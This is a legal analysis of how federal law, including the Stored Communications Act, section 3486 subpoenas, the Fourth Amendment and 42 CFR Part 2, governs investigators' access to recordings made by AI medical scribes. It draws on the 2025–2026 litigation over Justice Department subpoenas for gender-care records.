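The Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986, restricts what email providers and certain other companies may disclose about their customers' communications and sets out what the government needs to compel disclosure. It covers electronic communication services, such as email, which let users send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which provide computer storage or processing "to the public", in the words of the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*. According to an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual, the drafters thought services open to the public needed stricter rules than private ones.

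A scribe vendor has a better argument that it provides remote computing than that it provides messaging, since messaging is not a scribe's main function. A scribe built into a video-visit platform may still be part of a messaging service. A scribe is probably open to the public if any clinic can sign up and pay for it, but one that a health system builds for its own doctors is not.

For section 2702 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code to protect the content of the recordings, the vendor must also hold them solely to store or process them for the clinic, and must have no authority to access them to provide any other service. Turning audio into a draft note is computer processing, so a vendor that does nothing else has a good case that it qualifies. The case is weaker if the contract lets the vendor build other products from the recordings. A clinic that gives a vendor broad rights over its data may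 therefore also be giving up some protection against government access.

If the Act applies, the rules depend on the type of service. Section 2703, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, requires a warrant for messages that a communication service has stored for 180 days or less. For content held by a remote computing service, investigators can use a warrant without notifying the customer. They can also use a subpoena, or a court order based on specific facts showing relevance, if they notify the customer first, though they can ask to delay that notice for 90 days at a time.

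The Act's text would let prosecutors get a vendor's audio with a section 3486 subpoena and notice to the clinic. *Warshak* casts doubt on that, because the court found the same subpoena provision unconstitutional as applied to email. A vendor that demanded a warrant would have to persuade a judge that a recorded visit deserves the same protection as email.

The Act protects the subscriber or customer, here the clinic. Any required notice goes to the clinic, and under the exceptions in the U.S. Code (2010) a remote computing service may disclose content if its subscriber consents. HIPAA still limits what the clinic can agree to, but the Act gives the patient no say. The Act gives weaker protection to account details such as names, addresses and connection records than to content, and investigators can get these details with a subpoena. They would show which clinician used the scribe and when,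 but not what anyone said.

| Who holds the audio or transcript | Does the Act apply? | What investigators need for the content | The "customer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, on its own computers | No | Any valid subpoena, order or warrant | None |
| Vendor that only transcribes and drafts, for any clinic that pays | Probably | A warrant; by the text, also a subpoena or court order with notice | Clinic |
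| Vendor that may use recordings for other products | Doubtful | If the Act does not apply, a subpoena may be enough | None, if the Act does not apply |
| Cloud host that stores the vendor's files | Almost certainly | Same as for a covered vendor | Vendor |

The cloud host fits the Act best, because it stores files for a fee and normally has no right to use their contents. But its customer is the vendor, so a host that gave notice of a demand would notify the vendor, and the clinic would find out only if the vendor told it.

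### Asking the customer before the provider

*Seeking Enterprise Customer Data Held by Cloud Service Providers*, issued by the U.S. Justice Department's computer crime section in December 2017, advises prosecutors to seek a business's data from the business itself rather than its cloud provider, if this is practical and will not compromise the investigation. The reasons it gives are mostly practical. A provider may have no tool for extracting one employee's files, or may hold only an encrypted copy. The business's lawyer can help investigators find the relevant records without collecting too much, and can raise privilege and other objections.

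A prosecutor who follows this advice would ask the clinic for the recording of a visit before asking the vendor. The clinic could then check the demand against the patient's chart, object to its scope and, unless prohibited, warn the patient.

Prosecutors can ask a provider under section 2703(f) to preserve a copy of the evidence while they approach the customer. The request needs no judge's approval, and the provider must keep the data for 90 days, which the government can extend for another 90. If a vendor deletes audio after 30 days, a request on day 29 would save the recording before the government had shown grounds to obtain it.

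The guidance makes exceptions, for example when a small medical practice is suspected of massive Medicare fraud and there may be nobody trustworthy to approach. Prosecutors may also go straight to the cloud provider if the customer's staff cannot isolate the right files or if disclosure would endanger a cooperating witness. So when the clinic itself is the suspect, the vendor may receive the demand first, and prosecutors are likely to want recordings of many patients. The guidance only makes recommendations to federal prosecutors. Clinics cannot enforce it, and state and local police need not follow it.

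Microsoft takes a similar position. Its *Law Enforcement Requests Report* says the company may reject a request if the government could lawfully go to the enterprise customer instead. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 190 law enforcement requests worldwide for enterprise accounts, compared with 27,412 for consumer accounts. In 96 of the 190 cases, Microsoft rejected the request, had no data or sent the police to the customer, or the police withdrew the request. Microsoft does not count the redirected requests separately, so outsiders cannot tell how often that policy succeeds.

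Microsoft had to hand over information in the other 94 cases. It disclosed customer content in 45 of them, and US law enforcement received the content in 31. None of these disclosures included content that commercial, public-sector or educational customers kept on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. That is mildly reassuring for clinics whose vendors store recordings on Azure.

Microsoft's figures have gaps that matter for medicine. The company generally counts a customer as an enterprise only if it buys more than 50 seats, which excludes many small practices. It reports US national security orders separately and does not break out figures for DAX Copilot, its own scribe.

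The number of cases in which Microsoft had to provide information has also been rising, from 48 in the first half of 2024 to 66, 73 and 94 in the following half-years, while total enterprise requests rose only from 166 to 190. Police may be drafting better demands, or may more often have a reason to avoid asking the customer directly. Because the numbers are small, a few large investigations could also account for much of the rise.

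### How a nondisclosure order works

A provider that receives a demand under the Stored Communications Act may normally tell its customer. Prosecutors who want to prevent this need a judge's order under section 2705(b). For example, prosecutors investigating the warehouse worker's coworker might want the recorded visit from the vendor, but fear that the clinic will tell the worker, who will tell the coworker. They would need such an order to stop the vendor from telling the clinic.

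1. The prosecutors apply to a judge for a nondisclosure order to accompany their subpoena or warrant. The vendor, the clinic and the patient normally take no part.
2. They must give the judge reason to believe that notice will cause at least one of five harms: danger to someone's life or safety, flight from prosecution, destruction of evidence, intimidation of witnesses, or serious damage to the investigation or delay of a trial.
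3. The judge decides whether the facts meet that standard and how long the order lasts.
4. The prosecutors serve the order on the vendor with the demand. The vendor must then keep the demand secret, but it can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order.
5. When the order expires or a judge lifts it, the vendor may tell the clinic. Section 2705(b) does not oblige it to, although its contract with the clinic may.

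The U.S. Department of Justice's *Supplemental Policy Regarding Applications for Protective Orders* (2022) requires prosecutors to explain which harms they expect in the particular case, and lets them request an order lasting more than a year only in exceptional circumstances. A supervisor must generally approve an extension that takes the total past 18 months. When prosecutors close a case, they must end the order unless a supervisor agrees that there is a compelling reason to keep it. The 2017 guidance also asks them to consider a narrower order that lets the provider tell a trusted official at the customer, such as a hospital's general counsel.

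In December 2023, a magistrate judge let prosecutors attach a nondisclosure order to any subpoena for user records they issued in one Washington investigation over the next year, provided they judged each time that disclosure would cause harm. The following month they subpoenaed the social media company X for records of two accounts, and X challenged the order. In July 2025 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for X in *In re Sealed Case*. It explained that the statute requires a court to decide whether disclosure would cause harm, and the magistrate judge had left that decision to the government. The magistrate judge's finding also did not account for how the facts might change over the year or whose accounts prosecutors might seek.

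The ruling is narrow. The court said a judge could issue one order covering several existing subpoenas, did not rule out a more limited order for future ones, and did not decide whether the original order violated the First Amendment. The ruling would help a vendor that received a generic order along with a subpoena for patients' recordings, but only if the vendor paid a lawyer to read the order and contest it.

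The reasons for a gag order can stay secret after the order ends. Google eventually told Jason Foster, a Senate lawyer, about a 2017 grand jury subpoena for his records. When a watchdog group later asked to see the applications that justified the secrecy, a court released only part of the file, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox*. A patient who learns of a demand years later may never find out why prosecutors wanted it kept secret.

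Section 2705(b) binds only providers that the Act covers. To bar a clinic, or a vendor outside the Act, from disclosing a demand, prosecutors need some other authority. Section 3486 supplies one for health care fraud subpoenas, and lets a judge forbid disclosure for up to 90 days at a time. Grand jury secrecy rules bind prosecutors and jurors but not the recipient of a subpoena. If a cover letter asks the vendor to keep a subpoena confidential but no order or statute requires it, the vendor is free to tell the clinic.

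### Whether the Fourth Amendment protects a recorded visit

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A patient who argues that prosecutors needed a warrant to obtain the recording of a visit from the clinic or vendor must first show that obtaining it was a search.

The main obstacle is the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips that the bank held. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held the same for the phone numbers a person dials. In both cases, the Court reasoned that the customer had voluntarily given the information to a company and so had no constitutional claim when the company gave it to the government.

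Courts have since limited the doctrine. *Warshak* protected the contents of email even though the provider could open it. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital in South Carolina had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and given positive results to the police under a policy it developed with them. The Supreme Court held that the tests were unreasonable searches if the patients had not consented, and recognized that patients normally expect test results to stay with medical staff. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court required a warrant for seven days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used.

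The latest ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, issued on June 29, 2026. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had a warrant ordering Google to identify phones that were nearby at the time, and the data led them to Okello Chatrie. The government argued that obtaining the data was not a search because it covered only two hours and Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service. Six justices disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of them that location records reveal far more than bank records do, that users regard their location records as their own, and that people do not give up their privacy by using ordinary phone services. The Court left the validity of the warrant to the appeals court.

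A patient can build a strong argument on these cases. A recorded visit may contain a confession, a diagnosis and an account of abuse, each of which reveals more about a person than a canceled check does. A visit's short length should not matter, because police recorded only 18 minutes of conversation in *Katz v. United States* (1967), the wiretapping case behind the modern test. The patient speaks to the doctor, and the vendor receives the words because the clinic bought its product. Under *Chatrie*, tapping "agree" to use a phone service does not amount to sharing private information with the world, and a patient who consents to a scribe in the exam room arguably has even less choice. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for different reasons, doubted that most Americans expect no privacy in records held by pharmacists or doctors.

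The government would answer that the patient chose to tell the doctor. The Court has long held that people who confide in someone take the risk that the listener will repeat or record it. A patient can usually decline the scribe and still be treated, whereas the Court considers a cell phone indispensable to modern life. The recording also looks more like the clinic's business record than the patient's own file. Chatrie could review, edit and delete his location history, but a patient usually has no account with the vendor and cannot delete anything. In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito pointed out that *Miller* remains good law, and argued that courts historically did not treat an order to produce documents as a search. The holding in *Chatrie* also concerns location data, and Alito complained that it gives lower courts little help with other kinds of records.

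The patient has a stronger Fourth Amendment claim over the audio and transcript than over the signed note. The note is the doctor's own account, a record that clinics have always kept and investigators have long been able to subpoena. The audio is the conversation itself, which is much closer to the phone call in *Katz* or the emails in *Warshak*. The government's best reply is that the patient has little control over the file, since the vendor's contract is with the clinic and the patient has few rights over the recording. *Ferguson* helps the patient less than it first appears to, because it involved a government hospital working with the police, not a private vendor answering a subpoena.

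Even if a judge finds that the government violated the Fourth Amendment by obtaining a recording, the recording might still be used at trial. Courts often admit evidence that police obtained in reasonable reliance on a warrant or statute, and Chatrie himself may lose for that reason. A defendant can also object only to violations of his own rights. A doctor charged with billing fraud could not exclude recordings on the ground that the government had violated the patients' privacy, and patients who face no charges have no trial at which to object. A judge is more likely to rule on the question early if a clinic or vendor refuses a subpoena and makes the government ask a court to enforce it, as the lawmakers urged pharmacies to do.

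## The Justice Department's subpoenas for gender-care records, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had sent more than 20 subpoenas to doctors and clinics that treat transgender minors. Several recipients refused to hand over patients' records, and the resulting cases tested how much medical information federal prosecutors can demand without a judge's prior approval. The disputes concerned charts, consent forms and billing files, but a judge would apply the same tests to a scribe's recording.

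The care includes counseling, drugs that delay puberty, hormones and surgery, which is rare for minors. Doctors often prescribe the drugs for uses that the Food and Drug Administration has not approved, a generally legal practice called off-label prescribing. Most major medical groups consider access to the treatment important, according to ABC News' *Appeals court sides with Trump in fight over subpoena* (2026). The Trump administration calls the care mutilation and has promised to end it.

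### How section 3486 works

The Attorney General can delegate the power to issue section 3486 subpoenas, and Brett Shumate, head of the department's Civil Division, issued the gender-care ones. The health care offenses that the section covers include billing fraud and violations of federal drug law that relate to a public or private health plan. The department relied on drug law, saying it was investigating "misbranding", which includes promoting a drug for an unapproved use or selling it without adequate directions.

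Before a subpoena's deadline, called the return date, a recipient that objects must petition a federal court where it does business. The department may seek enforcement where the recipient is based or does business, or in a district where the department is investigating.

Judges give these subpoenas only limited review. In the Philadelphia case, Judge Mark Kearney set out the test that applies there. The government must have a legitimate purpose, ask for relevant information that it does not already have, and follow the steps in the statute. The demand also cannot be unreasonably broad or burdensome. A judge may refuse to enforce a subpoena issued in bad faith, for example to harass the recipient, but the recipient has a heavy burden to show it.

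The statute limits how the government uses a patient's records more than it limits their collection. Apart from the exceptions for health care cases and good cause described earlier, prosecutors may not use a patient's health information against that patient. A judge deciding whether there is good cause must weigh the public interest against the harm to the patient, to the doctor-patient relationship and to treatment. The limit on use protects only the person the information is about. If prosecutors obtained the warehouse worker's recording under section 3486, they normally could not use it to charge him with possessing pills, but this provision would not stop them from using it against his coworker.

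To get a 90-day secrecy order under the section, the department must show that the records may be relevant and that disclosure could cause one of the harms that justify an order under the Stored Communications Act, other than general damage to the investigation. The recipient may still tell a lawyer about the subpoena. The department publicized the gender-care subpoenas as a group, but the statute did not require it to notify any patient.

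### What the subpoenas demanded

In an executive order of January 28, 2025, President Trump told the department to prioritize investigations of anyone misleading the public about the treatments' long-term effects. In April, Attorney General Pam Bondi pledged that the department would "bring these practices to an end". On June 11, Shumate told his lawyers to use all available resources and issued more than 20 subpoenas. Rhode Island Hospital received its subpoena in July.

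The subpoena to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia contained 15 requests. Most concerned the hospital's business, including personnel files, billing codes, insurance claims and correspondence with drug makers. Boston Children's Hospital faced a demand for files on about 2,000 employees, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Blocks DOJ Subpoena Targeting Gender Affirming Care Records*. The Philadelphia case turned on these requests about patients:

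- Request 11 sought the name, date of birth, Social Security number, address and parents or guardians of every patient with a prescription for puberty blockers or hormones.
- Request 12 sought documents on the diagnoses and assessments behind each prescription.
- Request 13 sought all documents on intake, informed consent and parental authorization, including anything the hospital had disclosed about off-label use and risks.

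These files are unusually personal because the Philadelphia hospital may ask a child about sexual history, past trauma, self-harm and conflict at home before treatment. The department told Kearney that it could compare charts with bills to find false diagnosis codes, and that missing warnings could show an intent to mislead. It also wanted names because parents and patients might be witnesses.

### The first rulings

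Judge Myong Joun in Massachusetts quashed the Boston subpoena on September 9, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Stops ‘Bad Faith’ DOJ Probe of Hospital’s Gender Care* reports that he found the department had failed to show a proper purpose. In his view, it had not disproved that its true goal was to abolish the care, which the Massachusetts constitution permits. He also wrote that the department had not offered "one iota of suspicion" that the hospital had engaged in illegal promotion.

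On October 27, Judge Jamal Whitehead in Seattle quashed the department's subpoena to QueerDoc, a small telehealth practice, on similar grounds. He found that the department had issued it to eliminate gender-affirming care, but he refused QueerDoc's request to seal the record.

The Philadelphia hospital objected more narrowly. It agreed to produce most of what the department wanted and asked Kearney to strike requests 11, 12 and 13. He did so on November 21, 2025, and gave two independent reasons.

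Kearney first addressed relevance, reasoning that federal drug law governs how companies label, promote and distribute drugs, not how a doctor diagnoses a child, explains risks or obtains consent. If the hospital had miscoded its bills, the evidence would be in claim forms and coding guidance, which it was not withholding. He considered it a fishing expedition to demand names as investigative leads.

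Kearney then held that the children's privacy would outweigh the department's need even if the files were relevant. He relied on *United States v. Westinghouse Electric Corp.* (1980), in which a federal workplace-safety agency had subpoenaed employees' medical records from their employer. In that case the Third Circuit, the appeals court covering Pennsylvania, recognized a constitutional privacy interest in medical records. It told judges to weigh seven factors:

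1. the type of record
2. the information it does or might contain
3. the harm a later disclosure could cause
4. the damage to the relationship in which someone created the record
5. the safeguards against further disclosure
6. the government's need
7. any law or public policy that favors access

Kearney found that the first four factors favored the children and that the lack of firm safeguards slightly favored them. The policy announced by the president and the attorney general favored disclosure. The department's need was weaker because the hospital was not contesting the other 12 requests.

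The *Westinghouse* argument is probably more useful for scribe recordings than the argument about motive, because a patient in an ordinary billing investigation could make it without proving that the government acted in bad faith. But in *Westinghouse* itself, the Third Circuit in 1980 let the agency see the employees' records once the employees had received notice and a chance to object individually. *Westinghouse* also binds federal trial judges only in the Third Circuit.

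In Pittsburgh, patients of the hospital system UPMC filed the challenge. In a September brief, the United States (2025) argued that Congress allowed only the recipient of a subpoena to object, and only before the return date. The court ruled for the patients on December 24, 2025. The dispute then moved to records without names. *Amici Curiae in Opposition to “Anonymized” Productions of Patient Records* (Shapiro, 2026), a brief filed in January by Pennsylvania's governor and a group of states, opposed giving the department those records too. The court ruled again on March 2, 2026, and a Rhode Island judge later listed that decision among seven that had found an improper purpose.

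### Conflicting orders on Rhode Island Hospital

Rhode Island Hospital negotiated instead of going to court. The August 7, 2025, return date passed while its lawyers and the Justice Department discussed what the hospital would produce, and by the following spring the hospital had handed over one six-page document. In February 2026 the hospital suggested search terms, and the department stopped replying. On April 28 the department asked for a meeting that week. Two days later, without warning the hospital, the department petitioned a court in Fort Worth, Texas, to enforce the subpoena, saying it was conducting the investigation there.

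Judge Reed O'Connor granted the petition the same day and gave the hospital until May 14 to produce everything. According to Law & Crime's *Mutually irreconcilable orders* (2026), he found that the department had authority to issue the subpoena, the documents were reasonably relevant and the demands were reasonable.

Rhode Island's Child Advocate, a state official who protects the rights of children in state care, learned of the subpoena from a department press release the next day. She asked the federal court in Rhode Island to quash it, and the hospital later did the same. On May 13 Judge Mary McElroy granted both requests and barred the department from receiving the patients' identifying or health information. She gave several reasons:

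- **No authorized purpose.** Doctors may lawfully prescribe approved drugs off label, so a hospital cannot break federal drug law merely because its doctors do so. The law also exempts drugs dispensed on a valid prescription from the labeling rule on which the department relied.
- **Improper purpose.** The department had publicly set out to end the care and had celebrated when hospitals cut back their programs. Its drug-law theory could not rescue the subpoena, because that theory failed.
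- **Privacy.** The children had a constitutional right to keep intimate medical information private, which McElroy traced to the Supreme Court's *Whalen v. Roe* (1977).

McElroy also found that the department had misled both courts. For example, it told O'Connor that it needed patient-level records without mentioning that it had accepted anonymized data elsewhere. At the hearing, the department's lawyers conceded that investigators would try to find and question the children and their caregivers. The Child Advocate represented only children in state care, but McElroy protected every minor's records because the hospital could not separate those children's files without first identifying them.

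Her order did not cancel O'Connor's. On May 18 he told the hospital to deliver the records to his own court by the next evening. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Still Demands Trans Care Data Despite Clashing Order* (2026) quotes him accusing the hospital of "flagrant attempts to avoid compliance". He also barred it from seeking relief in any other court, according to the ACLU of Rhode Island's *After Appeals Court Denies Child Advocate’s Emergency Motion*. The Child Advocate asked the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, to stop the transfer, but the judges refused on May 19. They saw no irreparable harm, because the records would be anonymized and O'Connor would keep them from the department until the appeals ended.

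Judge Joshua Dunlap agreed. He also doubted that the Child Advocate could bring the case, and thought that any challenge to O'Connor's order belonged in Texas or in the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from O'Connor's court. Dunlap wrote that courts should enforce a subpoena unless the agency's claim of authority is "obviously apocryphal". He added that McElroy had not analyzed the theory that drug makers and distributors broke the law, and had not explained how the Fourteenth Amendment restrains the federal government. Patients can probably avoid the Fourteenth Amendment problem by invoking the Fifth Amendment, which binds federal prosecutors and was the basis of the California ruling described earlier.

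The First Circuit heard the Boston and Rhode Island appeals on October 7, 2026. Talking Points Memo's *Trump Admin Keeps Digging for Info About Trans Kids in Blue States* reports that Judge Lara Montecalvo asked whether forum shopping is evidence of bad faith. The judges also tried to work out what would happen if they and the Fifth Circuit reached opposite results.

### The Ninth Circuit's reversal

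On August 14, 2026, the department won its first appeal over these subpoenas. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, reversed Whitehead's QueerDoc ruling by two votes to one. Bea wrote the majority opinion in *QueerDoc, PLLC v. USDOJ* (2026), and Paez dissented.

Judge Carlos Bea held that QueerDoc had not met its "heavy burden" of showing an improper purpose. He wrote that the president may direct the department to use its powers "in a manner that aligns with his broader policy goals" (Scarcella, 2026, *US appeals court revives Justice Department subpoena to gender-affirming care provider*). "Every President has law enforcement priorities, just as every President has signature policies," Bea wrote. He called the medical question "an unsettled scientific debate" and said the administration could also oppose the treatment on ethical grounds. The administration's public opposition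 to the care therefore did not prove that the department had issued an otherwise valid subpoena in bad faith.

Judge Richard Paez saw "a mountain of evidence" that the department was using the threat of criminal investigation to make providers stop offering the care. He wrote that a president may oppose a practice, but the department may not "exceed its statutory authority and issue pretextual subpoenas". According to the law firm Horvitz & Levy's summary, *Presidential order establishing policy to eliminate gender-affirming care* (2026), he also said that the department had been late in submitting evidence that the subpoena was relevant, and that an appeals court should overturn a trial judge's finding of bad faith only if it is clearly wrong.

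Paez has the better argument on deference to the trial judge, who examined the department's conduct and found a motive. Bea's worry is also reasonable, since most administrations announce enforcement priorities, and treating every such announcement as bad faith would block many ordinary investigations. But if a promise to end a lawful treatment is not enough to prove bad faith, it is unclear how a subpoena recipient could ever prove it.

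QueerDoc does not have to produce anything yet. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back for Whitehead to decide whether the subpoena is too broad or too burdensome for a small practice.

The majority's view of drug law may matter more for recorded visits than its view of presidential power. The majority held that QueerDoc's website, including its instructions to patients and its claims about whether the drugs' effects are reversible, could amount to mislabeling. A doctor's spoken advice is not labeling, because labeling must be written, printed or graphic. But prosecutors in the western states could now argue that a recording shows whether the doctor repeated the website's claims. Kearney's reasoning would exclude that evidence, because he held that federal drug law does not govern what doctors tell their patients.

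### From administrative subpoenas to a grand jury

In May 2026, while the administrative subpoenas were failing in most courts, federal prosecutors in northern Texas used a grand jury to demand records from New York City hospitals, including NYU Langone and Mount Sinai. Both had said they would redact patients' identities if they had to produce records, according to *NYC families get reprieve in fight over trans youths' medical records* (Heyward, 2026). Patients sued in June with the help of civil rights groups.

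Judge Katherine Polk Failla temporarily blocked the subpoenas on June 24. The Associated Press reported that she accused the department of turning to criminal investigation to obtain records that judges had repeatedly refused it in civil cases. She found that the investigation did not outweigh the patients' privacy interests, and issued a longer-lasting injunction on July 6. The department asked the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, to suspend that injunction during its appeal. The Advocate's *Trans kids’ medical records remain private after Trump DOJ loses again* (2026) reports that the court refused in a single sentence on August 26. Geidner (2026) noted that two of the three judges were Trump appointees and that none noted a dissent. The court gave no reasons, so the order gives little indication of who will win the appeal.

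The patients lost some legal protection when the Justice Department moved to a grand jury. HIPAA's three-part test does not apply to grand jury subpoenas, and section 3486 limits the use of health information against a patient only if the government obtained it under that section. The patients in New York and in the California case over Stanford's children's hospital therefore had to rely on the Constitution.

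### Whether these demands reach a vendor's recordings

Section 3486 covers "any records or other things relevant to the investigation", which is broad enough to include audio. If a scribe recorded a doctor explaining puberty blockers to a family, the recording would also fit Request 13, which sought documents on informed consent and risks. Arguing that a recording is not a "document" would be a weak defense, because the federal rules for civil lawsuits list sound recordings among the materials a party can demand, and a judge would probably read a subpoena the same way. NCYL (2026), a youth-rights law group that filed a brief in the Rhode Island appeal, describes the subpoena in that case as reaching documents that reveal children's conversations with their providers.

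If the department subpoenas a clinic whose vendor holds the audio, the argument would be about whether the clinic controls the recording. The clinic has control if it can download the file or demand a copy under its contract.

The answer is less certain if the clinic receives only the finished note and its contract does not mention audio. The Ninth Circuit held in *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999) that control means a legal right to obtain the documents. Federal courts in New York also consider whether the recipient could get them in practice. A California clinic could therefore argue that it does not control the audio, while a New York clinic might have to ask its vendor for the recording.

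HIPAA makes it harder for a clinic to argue that it doesn't control the audio its vendor holds. A BAA must require the vendor to make PHI available when patients ask to see their designated record set, and to return or destroy PHI when the contract ends, if feasible. A clinic that classifies audio as part of that set has a legal right to get it from the vendor, so it probably controls the audio. A clinic that excludes audio has a better argument, but only if its contract and software give it no other access.

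A subpoena to the vendor avoids the question, because the vendor possesses the files. The department had to send separate subpoenas to more than 20 providers, several of which fought back. A scribe vendor that served many of those providers could hold recordings from all of them, and one subpoena might collect them all. The vendor could object that the demand is too broad, but it would have trouble showing that compliance was a burden because the recordings would be easy to copy.

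### Who would object

In the cases that blocked or narrowed a demand, the objection came from a provider, from patients or from a state official acting for children:

| Recipient | Who objected | Main rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Children's Hospital | Hospital | Quashed September 9, 2025; appeal heard October 7, 2026 |
| QueerDoc | Practice | Quashed October 27, 2025; reversed August 14, 2026 |
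| Children's Hospital of Philadelphia | Hospital; patients also filed a motion | Patient requests struck November 21, 2025 |
| UPMC | Patients | Rulings for patients December 24, 2025 and March 2, 2026 |
| Rhode Island Hospital, in Texas | Nobody before the first order, because the hospital had no notice | Enforced April 30, 2026 |
| Rhode Island Hospital, in Rhode Island | Child Advocate and hospital | Quashed May 13, 2026 |
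| New York City hospitals (grand jury) | Patients | Injunction July 6, 2026; left in place August 26 |

Providers that objected to the subpoenas faced prolonged litigation. Rhode Island Hospital had to litigate before two trial courts and two appeals courts, under threat of contempt and with conflicting orders. QueerDoc, which the American Civil Liberties Union represented, won in October 2025 but was back before the trial judge ten months later. Some hospitals, even in states that protect gender care, have stopped offering it rather than fight the department, according to Talking Points Memo.

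In the Philadelphia case, the department questioned whether the hospital could raise a Fourth Amendment claim for its patients and argued that patients could not challenge the subpoena themselves. Judge Kearney noted that together these positions would leave nobody to assert the patients' privacy. He let the hospital do so because it faced contempt, depended on its patients' trust and was the only party certain to know about the subpoena. Patients had filed their own motion in the case on September 22, 2025, which the department opposed.

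Other judges have let patients object on their own behalf. McElroy cited the UPMC ruling and a January decision by the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2026), on Children's National Hospital, to support the view that disclosure would injure the patients' own privacy rights. She relied on both to let the Child Advocate sue, the part of her ruling that Dunlap doubted. The New York injunction is stronger evidence that patients can act alone, because the hospitals there had offered to redact the records and the patients wanted to stop the disclosure.

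If a scribe vendor received the same subpoena, section 3486 would give the vendor the right to petition, as "the person or entity summoned". The clinic and the patient would have to persuade a judge to hear them. Kearney's reasons for letting a hospital defend its patients only partly apply to a vendor. The vendor would also face contempt, but it has no relationship with the patients and may never have had contact with them. It would be concerned about its customers, and a vendor with hundreds of clinics may not want a costly dispute over one of them.

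The statute also gives the vendor a reason to comply without telling the clinic. Anyone who obeys a section 3486 subpoena in good faith is immune from lawsuits by customers or others over producing the records or not telling the customer about it. A clinic whose contract promised notice might therefore be unable to collect damages if the vendor gave none. Unless a judge had ordered secrecy, the vendor could still warn the clinic, which could then petition the court or ask to join the case.

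Patients who went to court in 2025 and 2026 could learn of the demands because the department publicized its subpoenas or because a hospital did, as when NYU Langone published the one it had received. A vendor subpoenaed in an ordinary fraud investigation would be unlikely to publicize the demand, and patients would have no press release to alert them.

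## Recordings made in an addiction treatment program

Suppose the warehouse worker enrolls at a methadone clinic to quit oxycodone, and the clinic uses an ambient scribe in counseling sessions. In one session he tells his counselor that he has sold two of his take-home methadone doses, that the coworker who used to supply his pills once stabbed a customer, and that he worries about deportation. Police hear about the session and want the recording.

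HIPAA would allow a program to hand over a recording in response to a grand jury subpoena. But addiction treatment records are also covered by stricter federal rules, 42 CFR Part 2 (usually called Part 2). Fear of prosecution and discrimination can keep people out of treatment, so the rules are meant to ensure that having a treatment record doesn't make a patient more vulnerable than someone who never sought help.

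In 2020 Congress told HHS to bring Part 2 closer to HIPAA. The resulting rule, *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder (SUD) Patient Records* (2024), made it easier for hospitals and insurers to share addiction records but strengthened the limits on using them against patients. Compliance became mandatory on February 16, 2026.

### Whether Part 2 applies

Part 2 protects records from a "Part 2 program". eCFR's *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records* defines this as a provider that has federal assistance and that both offers diagnosis, treatment or referral for substance use disorders and holds itself out as doing so. A methadone clinic clearly meets the requirement to offer these services and hold itself out as offering them.

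The second test is easy to meet. According to eCFR's *Applicability*, a program has federal assistance if it takes part in Medicare, receives federal money in any form, has tax-exempt status, or holds a federal registration to dispense controlled substances for addiction treatment. A methadone clinic needs federal authorization to operate, so it meets the test even if it takes no federal money. A private, for-profit counseling program with no federal license or funding might not meet it, and a federal court paying for one patient's place there would not change that.

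In a general hospital, Part 2 covers only units that present themselves as treating addiction and staff whose primary, identified job is to treat it. Emergency room staff who treat an overdose are normally not covered. A hospital that buys one scribe for all its departments may therefore have some recordings that Part 2 protects and others that it doesn't in the same vendor account.

Part 2 probably doesn't protect the recording of the warehouse worker's earlier visit to his family doctor. He talked about buying oxycodone and the doctor noted his opioid use, but noting information about addiction does not make a doctor a Part 2 program. If he describes the same purchases to his doctor and his counselor, police need much more to get the counselor's recording than the doctor's.

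Family doctors who prescribe buprenorphine, another medicine for opioid addiction, are harder to classify. Commenters asked HHS to confirm that prescribing such drugs does not by itself make a practice a Part 2 program. HHS replied that it depends on the facts, including how the practice describes and publicizes its services. A practice that advertises addiction treatment on its website is much more likely to qualify than one that prescribes the drug to a few existing patients.

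Records that a methadone clinic sends to a family doctor remain Part 2 records. But if a counselor at the clinic phones the doctor with the patient's consent, the doctor's written account of the call is not a Part 2 record. This exception covers information that the doctor has "reduced to writing", so it is unclear whether it also covers audio of the call recorded by the doctor's own scribe.

Part 2 does not apply to the medical care that the Department of Veterans Affairs provides. A separate statute, 38 U.S.C. 7332, governs the department's addiction records, so a veteran at a VA methadone clinic has to rely on that law.

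### The vendor as a qualified service organization

Part 2 defines records as any information about a patient, "whether recorded or not", that a program creates, receives or acquires. The definition lists emails, voice mails and texts as examples, so it should cover a scribe's audio, transcript and drafts. The rules also protect unrecorded information, so police cannot avoid them by asking the counselor to repeat the conversation.

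A program generally needs the patient's written consent before it shares records with an outside company. One exception covers a qualified service organization (QSO), a company that provides services such as data processing to the program. The company must agree in writing that Part 2 fully binds it and that, if necessary, it "will resist in judicial proceedings any efforts to obtain access" that Part 2 does not permit. HIPAA does not require a BAA to include a promise to resist in court.

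The 2024 rule made it less clear whether every scribe vendor has to make this promise. HHS added a sentence to the definition of a QSO, which now "includes" a business associate of a program that is also a HIPAA covered entity. Most scribe vendors fit that description. On one reading, the new sentence is a separate route to QSO status, so a vendor with an ordinary BAA qualifies without promising anything more. On the other, it only confirms that business associates can be QSOs, and they must still sign the agreement.

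An advocacy organization asked HHS to confirm the second reading. HHS said it would consider further guidance but did not answer directly. Elsewhere in the document, it wrote that QSO agreements "should be understood as distinct" from BAAs. Two law firms take this to mean that the promise is still necessary. Holland & Hart's *Update Business Associate Agreements to Comply with New Substance Use Disorder Record* (2026) advises programs to add it to their BAAs, and Hancock Daniel's *OCR and SAMHSA Issue Final Rule Aligning Part 2 and HIPAA* also concludes that a written agreement is still required.

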